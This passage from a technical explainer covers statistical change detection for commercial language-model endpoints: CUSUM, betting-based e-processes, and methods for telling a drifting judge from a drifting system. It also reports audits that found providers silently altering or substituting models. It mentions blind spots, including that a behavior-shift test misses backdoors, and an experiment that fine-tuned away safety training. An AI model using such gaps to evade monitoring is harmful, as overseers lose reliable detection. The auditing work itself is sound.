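The table applies both approximations to one reading an hour and one false alarm a year.

| "Yes" share moves from 50% to | $D$ | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with the threshold adjusted to one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 25 hours | about 20 hours |
| 70% | 0.082 | 4.6 days | 2.8 days |
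| 60% | 0.020 | 19 days | 9 days |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 75 days | 24 days |

For the move to 55%, an auditor with a threshold of 9.08 gets a false alarm about once in 200 years instead of once a year. The threshold for one false alarm a year is about 3.9, which shortens the detection delay from months to weeks. It makes sense to start with the safe threshold of $\ln(\text{average run length})$ and then use simulation to choose a lower one.

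The delay also follows the inverse-square rule. Halving the shift from 10 points to 5 cuts $D$ to a quarter, which by Lorden's formula makes the delay four times as long.

Making false alarms rarer adds comparatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. In Lorden's formula, allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year lengthens the delay by about a quarter, and allowing one a year across all 189 endpoints combined lengthens it by 58%. The number of requests has a larger effect. If the auditor sends 15 independent requests an hour, the same number as B3IT, and the change moves each prompt from 50% to 55%, the delay falls from 75 days to five.

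### When the auditor doesn't know what will change

CUSUM requires $f_1$, but an auditor rarely knows in advance how an update will alter the answers. A wrong guess can delay the alarm or prevent it. If the auditor tunes the sum to 90% and the share of "Yes" answers rises to 70%, each reading lowers the sum by 0.07 on average. The sum can then reach the threshold of 9.08 only through a chance run of "Yes" answers, which takes roughly a week on average, compared with 4.6 days by Lorden's formula for a sum tuned to 70%. The sum tuned to 90% climbs steadily only if the true share is above 73%. A sum tuned to 55% does climb when the share rises to 90%, but at a fifth of the best rate, and neither sum reacts if the share falls.

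One remedy is to run several sums at once, such as for 10%, 45%, 55% and 90%, and raise an alarm if any of them reaches the threshold. Four sums can produce up to four times as many false alarms, which the auditor can offset by raising $b$ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$.

The generalized likelihood ratio method fits $f_1$ to the readings since each possible change date and calculates how much better $f_1$ explains them than $f_0$ does. For yes/no readings, this is the number of readings multiplied by the divergence of their "Yes" share from the original share. If 30 of the last 40 answers were "Yes", the evidence for a change 40 readings ago is $40 \times 0.131 = 5.2$. The method has to repeat this for every possible date, so Xie and colleagues describe versions that consider only a recent window. An alternative averages over many candidate distributions instead of picking the best one.

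Nobody can write down $f_0$ or $f_1$ for whole answers, but a monitor can use a kernel instead. Xie and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the latest $B$ readings with several blocks of $B$ reference readings, averages the MMD estimates, and divides the result by its standard deviation. A published approximation links the alarm threshold to the average run length, so the auditor doesn't need to run long simulations. But the monitor discards readings older than the latest $B$, so if $B$ is small, it will detect small changes slowly or not at all.

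Errors in $f_0$ can be just as damaging. A sum designed to detect a rise from 50% to 55% starts climbing if the true share is already above 52.5%. With 50 reference draws, B3IT's usual number, the standard error of the estimated share is 7 points, so error in the reference alone could easily cause a false alarm. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 draws. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) addresses this problem for yes/no readings and compares detection delays when the change comes after 50 readings and after 300.

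### The Page–Hinkley test

The Page–Hinkley test belongs to the same family as CUSUM but doesn't require either distribution. It compares each reading with the average of the readings so far. To detect a fall in a score $x$ with running mean $\bar{x}$, the monitor computes

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (\bar{x}_i - x_i - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ is more than $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. The tolerance $\delta$ makes the sum drift downward as long as the score is stable, and $\lambda$ plays the role of $b$.

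A public dashboard uses this test on daily median scores, with separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use, $\lambda$ is 0.50 and the statistic must stay above it for three consecutive daily runs. Each detector needs ten days of scores before it can raise an alarm. If scores run from 0 to 1, a sudden fall of 0.05 adds at most 0.04 a day to the statistic, so the coding detector would need at least eight days to raise an alarm.

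To catch a sudden collapse sooner, the site runs two fixed tasks every hour and compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The check reports a change only if the average has fallen by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. Because the site repeats the test every hour, relying on the p-value alone would produce far more false alarms.

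The test has no guarantee like CUSUM's $e^b$ bound, since $\delta$ and $\lambda$ don't come from a likelihood ratio. The dashboard's operators say they chose both by trying different values on their own score history. A detector for falling scores also misses improvements and any change that doesn't affect the score.

### Dating the change

An alarm always comes after the change, and a customer who wants to know which results to distrust needs the earlier date. CUSUM provides an estimate at no extra cost, because its sum can also be written as a maximum over all possible starting dates:

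$$W_n = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{1 \leq k \leq n} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ell(x_i)\Big)$$

The most likely change date is the $k$ that gives the maximum, which is the first reading after the sum was last at zero. If the alarm comes at hour 500 and the sum was last at zero at hour 476, the best estimate of the change date is hour 477.

This date is typically off by on the order of $1/D$ readings, which is about 3 hours for a move from 50% to 90% and more than a week for a move from 50% to 55%. With logprob tracking's two windows, $S$ is highest when one window holds only old responses and the other only new ones, so the change happened about 24 hours before the peak.

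The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence over all possible dates instead of using only the best one. Its statistic starts at zero, and each reading updates it by

$$T_n = (1 + T_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(x_n)}$$

In the example with 50% and 90%, a "Yes" multiplies $1 + T_{n-1}$ by 1.8 and a "No" multiplies it by 0.2. Two "Yes" answers followed by a "No" give $T_n$ values of 1.8, 5.04 and 1.21.

If nothing has changed, the average of $T_n$ grows by 1 per reading, so the average value of $T_n$ at a false alarm equals the average number of readings before it. That number can't be below the threshold, because $T_n$ must reach the threshold to raise an alarm. An auditor who wants an average run length of at least 8,760 hours can therefore set the threshold to 8,760. To a first approximation, the delay is the same as CUSUM's. The procedure comes closer to the best possible delay if the criterion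 is the average delay after a period without a false alarm, rather than Lorden's worst case.

### Slow drift

Provider updates are often sudden, but a gradual rollout or a series of small updates can change an endpoint in steps too small for a rule that compares adjacent windows to detect. For example, if an endpoint's logprobs drifted by 0.5 a day in the same direction, logprob tracking's $S$ would stay near 0.5, below the floor of 1.0, even though the logprobs would have moved by 3.5 after a week.

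The Page–Hinkley test does better, although its running mean also follows the drift, with a lag. With the dashboard's settings for coding, a score that fell by 0.1 points a day from the start would trigger an alarm after about 55 days, when it would be 5.5 points lower.

A fixed baseline is the most reliable of the three against slow drift, because the distance from it keeps growing. But *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites work on groups of AI agents that learn and adapt after deployment, for which fixed baselines may be inadequate. A version-pinned endpoint is not supposed to change, so its auditor should keep the original reference even after adopting a newer one for daily monitoring.

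### Daily cycles and dependent readings

The run lengths above are based on the assumptions that readings are independent and that their distribution stays constant until the change. A busy server may violate both. The rounding errors that break a tie depend on the server's load, so the share of "Yes" answers could vary between day and night even if the provider changes nothing.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such cycles in a pinned version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours at temperature 1 and scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months. But a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves, found six periods that were stronger than expected by chance. Together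 they explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and their combined effect on the score varied by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest.

The evidence for load cycles is weaker than it appears from these figures. None of the six periods was 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which would produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, but they found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9. The spacing of the peaks implies that the analysis covered nearly 90 frequencies, so if the 95% threshold applied to each one separately, about four would have exceeded it by chance. The study also tested only one model on one problem. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, but its average performance was relatively stable over five days.

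Even a modest cycle affects a sensitive monitor. Stability Monitor usually collects a sample within ten minutes, so a baseline taken on a busy afternoon reflects only that afternoon's load, and samples taken at night could differ from it every time. Logprob tracking's windows each cover 24 hours, which averages out a daily cycle but not a weekly one.

Dependence between readings also causes false alarms. If each reading has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the sum of the readings has about 1.9 times the variance it would have if they were independent. By the continuous approximation, a CUSUM monitor that looks for a move from 50% to 55% and is set to raise one false alarm a year will then raise one about every 77 days.

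CUSUM still works if the auditor can model the dependence between readings. Each step then compares the probability of the new reading, given all earlier ones, under the pre-change and post-change models. Xie and colleagues report that this procedure remains close to optimal for long run lengths under certain conditions. A more practical approach is to spread the reference sample over at least a full week and compare each reading with reference readings from the same hour and weekday. The auditor can then replay the monitor on parts of the endpoint's history with no apparent change, keeping whole days together to preserve the dependence, and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

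## How can a monitor be checked at any moment without extra false alarms?

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the auditor decides in advance how many answers to collect. An auditor who recomputes it after every answer and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will eventually raise an alarm even if the endpoint has not changed. Xie points out that repeated prompting and selective use of a model's answers create the same problem. CUSUM lets the auditor check after every reading, but it limits only the average rate of false alarms, and the auditor has to specify the distribution after the change.

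Another approach treats evidence as money won by betting against the null hypothesis. The auditor can check the winnings after every answer, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose an endpoint answers a tied prompt "Yes" half the time, and the auditor starts with a stake of $1. The auditor bets as if the share of "Yes" answers had risen to 90%. Each "Yes" then multiplies the stake by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each "No" multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the average multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$, so the bet is fair and the auditor can't expect to gain.

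| "Yes" answers in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $1.80 | $3.24 | $5.83 | $10.50 | $18.90 | $34.01 |

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For 5%, that is $20, which takes six "Yes" answers in a row. The rule rests on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If $W_t$ is the stake after $t$ answers and the null hypothesis holds,

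$$P(W_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \leq \alpha.$$

To see why, imagine many auditors who all play this game against unchanged endpoints and stop once they have at least $20. The bets are fair, so the average stake stays at $1. If more than 5% of the auditors ever reached $20, the money held by that group alone would push the average above $1. In this game only about 3.5% get there, because the stake usually jumps past $20.

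An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when the auditor chooses to stop. In the example, its logarithm is the sum of log-likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses, without the resets. If the true share of "Yes" answers is 90%, the stake reaches $20 after about nine answers on average.

The auditor can change the bet before each answer, as long as the new bet depends only on earlier answers. Splitting the stake is also fair. An auditor who doesn't know which answer might become more common can put 50 cents on 90% "Yes" and 50 cents on 90% "No". Six identical answers then bring the total to only $17, so it takes seven to trigger the alarm, but the alarm can detect a shift towards either answer.

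### When the reference is an estimate

The bet is fair only if the true share is 50%, and the auditor usually has to estimate that share from reference samples. Suppose the true share is 55%, but the auditor estimates it at 50% and bets on 55%. The multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, and their average is 1.01. On an unchanged endpoint, the stake tends to grow by about 0.5% per answer and reaches $20 after about 600 answers. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and a false alarm is practically certain.

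One remedy is to bet against a range of shares. If the null hypothesis is that the share of "Yes" answers is at most 60%, a bet on 90% has a multiplier of 1.5 for a "Yes" and 0.25 otherwise. The average multiplier is 1 if the share is exactly 60% and lower if the share is lower, so the guarantee holds for the whole range. It now takes eight "Yes" answers in a row to raise the alarm, instead of six.

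The auditor can also avoid estimating the reference distribution by betting on how new answers differ from old ones. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with scores for one behavior, such as toxicity. For each prompt, the test follows these steps:

1. Get one answer from the baseline model and one from the current model.
2. Have a scoring program rate both answers from 0 to 1. The ratings are $b$ for the baseline and $b'$ for the current model.
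3. Pass both ratings through a small neural network $\phi$, which has trained only on earlier ratings and whose output always lies between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the stake by $1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$.

If the network returns 0.1 for the baseline's rating and −0.2 for the current model's, the stake grows by 30%. If the model hasn't changed, $b$ and $b'$ have the same distribution, so the two $\phi$ terms cancel on average and the bet is fair whatever that distribution is. When the old version is no longer available, the auditor can use stored answers as the baseline, using each one only once.

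### How many prompts the behavior test needed

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. They used Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is, as the scoring program. With a 5% limit on false alarms and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions further from the original.

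Each original model was also compared with itself over 4,000 prompts, with a check after every 25. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the ratings so far, repeated at each check, raised four. That difference is small given 160 checks per run, and there were too few false alarms to prove much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test probably raised fewer than it would on independent samples, because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes their ratings more alike.

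An auditor may want to ignore small changes. The full version of the test therefore has a tolerance $\epsilon$ and uses the multiplier

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The null hypothesis is now that the distance between the two models is at most $\epsilon$. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network can achieve. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the distance exceeds $\epsilon$ and the network learns well enough, the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually.

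To choose $\epsilon$, they measured how far a change they considered harmless moved the ratings. Changing Llama 3 8B's sampling settings, including a rise in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, gave a distance of 0.0038. With this tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test still detected all five versions of the model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run. The drawback is that over 1,000 prompts, the tolerance divides the stake by $e^{3.8}$, or about 45.

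A tolerance can also hide a large change. In a test of translation quality, $\epsilon$ was the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, $\epsilon$ was 0.0072, and the test detected a switch to another model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. For Llama 3 70B, $\epsilon$ was 0.0604, and the test didn't detect a switch to Aya-23-35B in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The two large models had similar translation scores after the prompt change.

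It is hard to say exactly how much change a given $\epsilon$ allows, because the auditor also has to estimate the distance. For two of the toxic models, the estimate was still rising with more training data when Richter and colleagues ran out of prompts. The test also misses any change that doesn't affect the chosen score, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to detect backdoors, which may never show up on ordinary prompts.

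### A new stake for every possible change date

A single stake works well when the auditor knows when a change might have happened, such as after an announced update. It works badly when the endpoint may stay the same for months, because a fixed bet, such as the one on 90% "Yes", shrinks the stake during the quiet period. The stake then has to recover after the change, like a CUSUM without resets.

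Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo proposed a general solution in 2023, called e-detectors. The auditor puts a new $1 into a separate game at every reading, so one game always starts right at the change. Adding up the money in all the games gives

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1}) \times (\text{multiplier at reading } t).$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. Using the largest wealth from any one game instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM. The Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee still holds, so the average run length to a false alarm is at least the alarm threshold.

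A threshold of $20 limits the probability of any false alarm to 5% for a single stake, but for an e-detector it guarantees only an average of 20 readings before a false alarm. Hourly monitoring with one false alarm a year therefore again requires a threshold of $8,760.

### Learning what to bet on

An e-detector can use any fair bet, including one that a program learns during monitoring. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to monitor a stream of texts or images. At each step, the program estimates when a change is most likely to have happened, labels the texts before that point "old" and the later ones "new", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier, $\hat{f}_t$, then scores the next text $X_t$ from 0 for old to 1 for new.

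To make the bet approximately fair, the program compares this rating with $\bar{c}_t$, the average rating that the same classifier gives to $m$ calibration texts from before monitoring began. The multiplier is

$$1 + \lambda\,\big(\hat{f}_t(X_t) - \bar{c}_t\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, 0.5 in the experiments. If the new text gets 0.9 and the calibration texts average 0.4, the multiplier is 1.25. The program must never train on the calibration texts, because their average would no longer be a fair estimate.

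Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee on the average run length holds in the limit as $m$ grows. In simulations, 30 calibration texts were enough to keep the average run length above its target, even when the target was 10,000. But this average can hide large differences between calibration sets. In one simulation, the ratings came from a fixed distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 ratings has a standard error of 0.04. If the calibration average is too low by that much, the money in an old game tends to grow by about 1.4% per reading, and an unchanged stream typically triggers a false alarm within a few hundred readings, even with a threshold of $8,760. About one calibration set in six has an average at least this low. Sets whose average is too high produce very long runs, which raise the average run length. With 1,000 calibration texts, an error of one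 standard error is too small to make the money grow. The problem may be smaller for a classifier that keeps changing, but an auditor planning to monitor for a year should collect far more than 30 texts.

The researchers compared several ways of representing a text. One used embeddings from a ready-made model. Another asked GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes/no questions whose answers seemed to be changing, and then to answer them for every text. A third monitor averaged the evidence from these two. They tested the monitors on four changes:

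| Stream | Change |
|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share that mention ambiance rises from 52% to 88% |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% |
| Doctors' edits to notes drafted by AI | The vendor updates the model in February 2026 |

Monitors that learned their bets were generally faster than those that watched for a fixed kind of change. On the reviews, the yes/no questions detected the change faster than every other method except a monitor that already knew the direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. One question the program found was whether a review mentions "ambiance or atmosphere". A fixed monitor that used the researchers' written description of the right topic was surprisingly slow, which suggests that an auditor who guesses the change correctly may still fail to express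 it in a useful form.

The doctors' notes are closest to an endpoint audit, because the vendor disclosed only the date of the update. Here the embeddings and the combined monitor detected the change fastest. The questions were more useful for explaining it, because they showed that doctors had to remove unnecessary text less often, which matched what the doctors reported.

These monitors watch ordinary traffic, so a change in what users send can also trigger an alarm. An auditor can avoid this problem by sending fixed prompts. The questions are also expensive, with a median cost of $2.26 for one stream of up to 350 reviews, about as much as a year of hourly B3IT checks on GPT-4.1. And if the provider changes GPT-4.1 mini, the model's answers to the questions may shift even though the texts haven't changed.

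### When the model that grades the answers changes

Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. If the grades fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people graded before monitoring began. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few new answers. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades must come from the judge.

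Li runs one e-process on the judge's grades for new answers and another on the anchors. The second uses the multiplier $1 + \lambda(q - g)$, where $g$ is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the average gap before monitoring. It detects a judge that has become harsher or more lenient, depending on the sign of the bet $\lambda$. The size of the bet depends on earlier gaps and stays small while they remain near $q$, so the e-process loses much less value during a quiet period than it would with the fixed bet on 90% "Yes".

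The experiments used two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (answers to users' requests) and TL;DR (summaries). Each stream had 1,200 items, with the change after item 300. Li repeated each test 60 times. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and raised most grades by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the same judge received a stricter prompt.

Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor grades, comparing the recent average with the baseline after every new grade at the 5% level. On streams where nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. When the judge did change, it raised an alarm in every run, but in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs the alarm came before the change. Its detection rate was 73% for all three kinds of change, regardless of their size. Because the test raised so many false alarms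 on unchanged streams, some of the alarms after the change were probably also due to chance.

The Page–Hinkley test was a stronger competitor. Li used 60 separate streams without a change to set its threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same limit as for the e-process. In the table, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR. Delays are medians, measured in items.

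| | Page–Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms without a change | 8% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
| New judge model: detected | 8% / 40% | 97% / 83% |
| New judge model: delay | 555 / 550 | 498 / 555 |
| Stricter prompt: detected | 65% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Stricter prompt: delay | 530 / 248 | 370 / 205 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25: detected | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Artificial drop of 0.25: delay | 295 / 165 | 120 / 140 |

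The e-process did much better on the subtle change and was usually faster on the others. It also needs no separate streams for setting a threshold, and its guarantee continues past 1,200 items, where the Page–Hinkley calibration ends. But every change came after item 300, and Li's e-process bases each bet on the average of all earlier gaps, so a change after months of stable grades would probably take longer to detect.

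The guarantee also requires an exact baseline. Li calculates it from stored grades and assumes that an unchanged judge would give the same grades again on average. But a live judge may grade the same answer differently from one day to the next. The stored average is then only an estimate, with the same risk of false alarms as in the 55% example.

### Deciding which model changed

An alarm from the anchors points to a change in the judge. An alarm from the new answers alone is ambiguous at first, because a stricter judge also lowers those grades and may set off that alarm before the anchor alarm. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the window closes, and to the system otherwise.

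The wait matters most when the judge becomes stricter. On HelpSteer2, with 200 anchors and one regraded every five items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs when the window was 50 items, and in 10 when it was 300. On TL;DR, where the strict prompt lowered grades more and the change showed up in the anchors sooner, the longer window reduced the errors from 5 to 0. When Li used only 50 anchors and regraded one every 20 items, the rule nearly always attributed the effect of an artificially harsh judge to the system. Evidence from the anchors therefore has to accumulate faster than evidence from the new answers, so a company that grades more new answers also has to regrade more anchors.

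If both models change, the rule attributes the change to the judge, because the judge's grades no longer reliably measure the system. The company then has to establish a new baseline before it can tell whether the answers have also become worse. The rule can also miss a real decline. With 200 anchors, it correctly identified a change in the system in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

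### The price compared with CUSUM

An auditor who knows both distributions loses nothing by betting, since the best bet uses the same likelihood ratio as CUSUM. An auditor who has to learn the share of "Yes" answers while betting does lose something. By a standard result on sequential prediction, after $n$ readings this auditor has roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the money of one who knew the share from the start. The table adds this loss to Lorden's formula for the delay, assuming hourly readings and one false alarm a year.

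| "Yes" share moves from 50% to | Delay if the auditor knows the new share | Delay if the auditor has to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 hours | 29 hours |
| 70% | 4.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 55% | 75 days | 108 days |

Learning makes the delay 17% longer for the largest change and 43% longer for the smallest. A wrong guess can lengthen the delay even more. For example, a CUSUM monitor tuned to 90% would hardly ever detect a move to 55% except by chance.

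An auditor who knows both distributions can also shorten CUSUM's delay by simulating it and lowering the threshold. A learned bet on whole texts has no formula to simulate from, so the auditor must either keep the guaranteed threshold or replay a long record of unchanged answers to find a lower one. Zhou and colleagues left e-detectors with fixed bets out of their comparison for a similar reason. Another betting method controls the average run length more tightly when the score is fixed in advance.

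CUSUM is therefore the better choice for a change the auditor can describe, such as a particular tie breaking in a known direction, while learned bets make more sense when the auditor can't say what an update will do. If the auditor knows the date of the update, a single stake placed on that date detects the change faster than either kind of continuous monitor. For the move to 90%, the stake reaches $20 after about nine answers, while a CUSUM monitor set to one false alarm a year by Lorden's formula needs about 25. However, the $20 threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the auditor starts a new stake.

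## What have audits of commercial endpoints found?

Since 2024, researchers have tested more than 300 commercial endpoints with these methods and flagged many of them. Some audits compare an endpoint with a trusted source of the advertised model, and others check whether the endpoint changes over time. The researchers rarely know what the provider was running, so their figures count alarms, few of which have a confirmed cause.

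### Llama endpoints against Meta's weights

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, including Amazon Bedrock, Azure, Groq and Perplexity. The endpoints served the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so the team could use Meta's published weights as the reference.

Hosts commonly run these weights at 16 bits instead of 32, and the researchers didn't want to flag a provider for that. They therefore used a composite null hypothesis, under which the endpoint matches either the 32-bit model or the 16-bit model. They ran the Hamming test against each version and raised an alarm only if both p-values were below 1%. If an endpoint serves the 16-bit weights, the comparison with the 16-bit reference gives a p-value below 1% at most 1% of the time, and requiring a second low p-value can't raise that rate. The test loses some power under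 this rule, because an altered model has to look different from both references to trigger an alarm.

Every endpoint received 25 Wikipedia prompts. The 8-billion-parameter models also received 20 programming tasks from HumanEval and 20 general instructions from the UltraChat dataset, with answers of up to 250 tokens. The researchers repeated each test on ten sets of samples and failed the endpoint if at least five of the ten runs flagged a difference. One set of prompts cost at most $0.93 per endpoint.

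Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. The programming and instruction prompts revealed more failures than the Wikipedia prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B, for example, passed on Wikipedia but failed on the other two sets. The 70-billion-parameter models were tested only on the Wikipedia prompts, so they had fewer chances to fail.

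Some of the failures were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo is from them. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama 3 8B. In one example, three of its continuations of a passage about a book all gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988. Three continuations from the reference gave Pocket Books in 1981, St. Martin's Press in 1990, and no publisher. Gao and colleagues infer that Perplexity's answers were less varied. A lower temperature could explain this, although they had requested a temperature of 1.

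Larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy on the programming tasks, but the relationship was only moderate ($R^2 = 0.39$).

No provider saw the results before publication, so none had confirmed them. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimizations that could alter answers. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI mentioned quantization. All of Together AI's endpoints still passed, but this is weak evidence that they were faithful, because the test compared answers character by character, and that version of the test had detected an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the paper's disclosure says he did the work in his role at Stanford.

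### Four months of logprobs

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Using an alarm rule that ignored small shifts, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

They didn't monitor every endpoint for the whole period, so the table counts endpoint-years. Twelve endpoints monitored for a month each make one endpoint-year.

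| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
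| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

A host can change how it serves a model even when the weights are public, and open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But if all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure count as closed, open-weight models also changed about four times as often, with about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year compared with 0.27 for closed models.

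At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. The endpoints may still have changed, because the rule could have missed small updates. The study also detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

The version-pinned `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, monitored from June to December 2025, was one of the OpenAI endpoints with no detected change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that it changed later. In an experiment that used it as an evaluator, a coupling score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment's software could also produce an exact zero every time, so the claim needs better evidence.

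Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That statement makes the Nebius alarms more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular one.

The 37 alarms also don't represent 37 separate model updates. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. In another case, on Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

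### A change that matched a changelog

For the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for border inputs and selected 53 to monitor. They sampled each one daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

One of the eight had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that it would send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different, larger model. A customer who relied on the model name alone would have missed the change.

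Two other alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar switch. This is a reasonable guess, but Together AI's changelog can't confirm what other hosts did.

The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The true gap may be larger, because the B3IT rule excluded changes that lasted less than four days. However, the B3IT sample was mostly inexpensive endpoints and included too few changes for a precise estimate.

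### One model at several hosts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* reports results from Stability Monitor, which tracked Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at several hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while almost every new sample from DeepInfra triggered a change event.

DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. If it sent requests to servers with different hardware or software, two samples could differ just because a different mix of servers had produced them. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

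They also compared the hosts with one another over two days. Samples from the same host were closer to each other than to samples from any other host, so the differences were consistent enough to identify the host. For daily comparisons, the system measures how far each host's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others and divides this by the median host's distance, so a score of 2 means twice the median distance. A high score shows that a host is unusual, but if most hosts share the same fault, the faithful host will get the high score.

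One alarm from this system has a confirmed cause. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the host Parasail, which said it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The model name had stayed the same, and nobody had intended to alter the answers.

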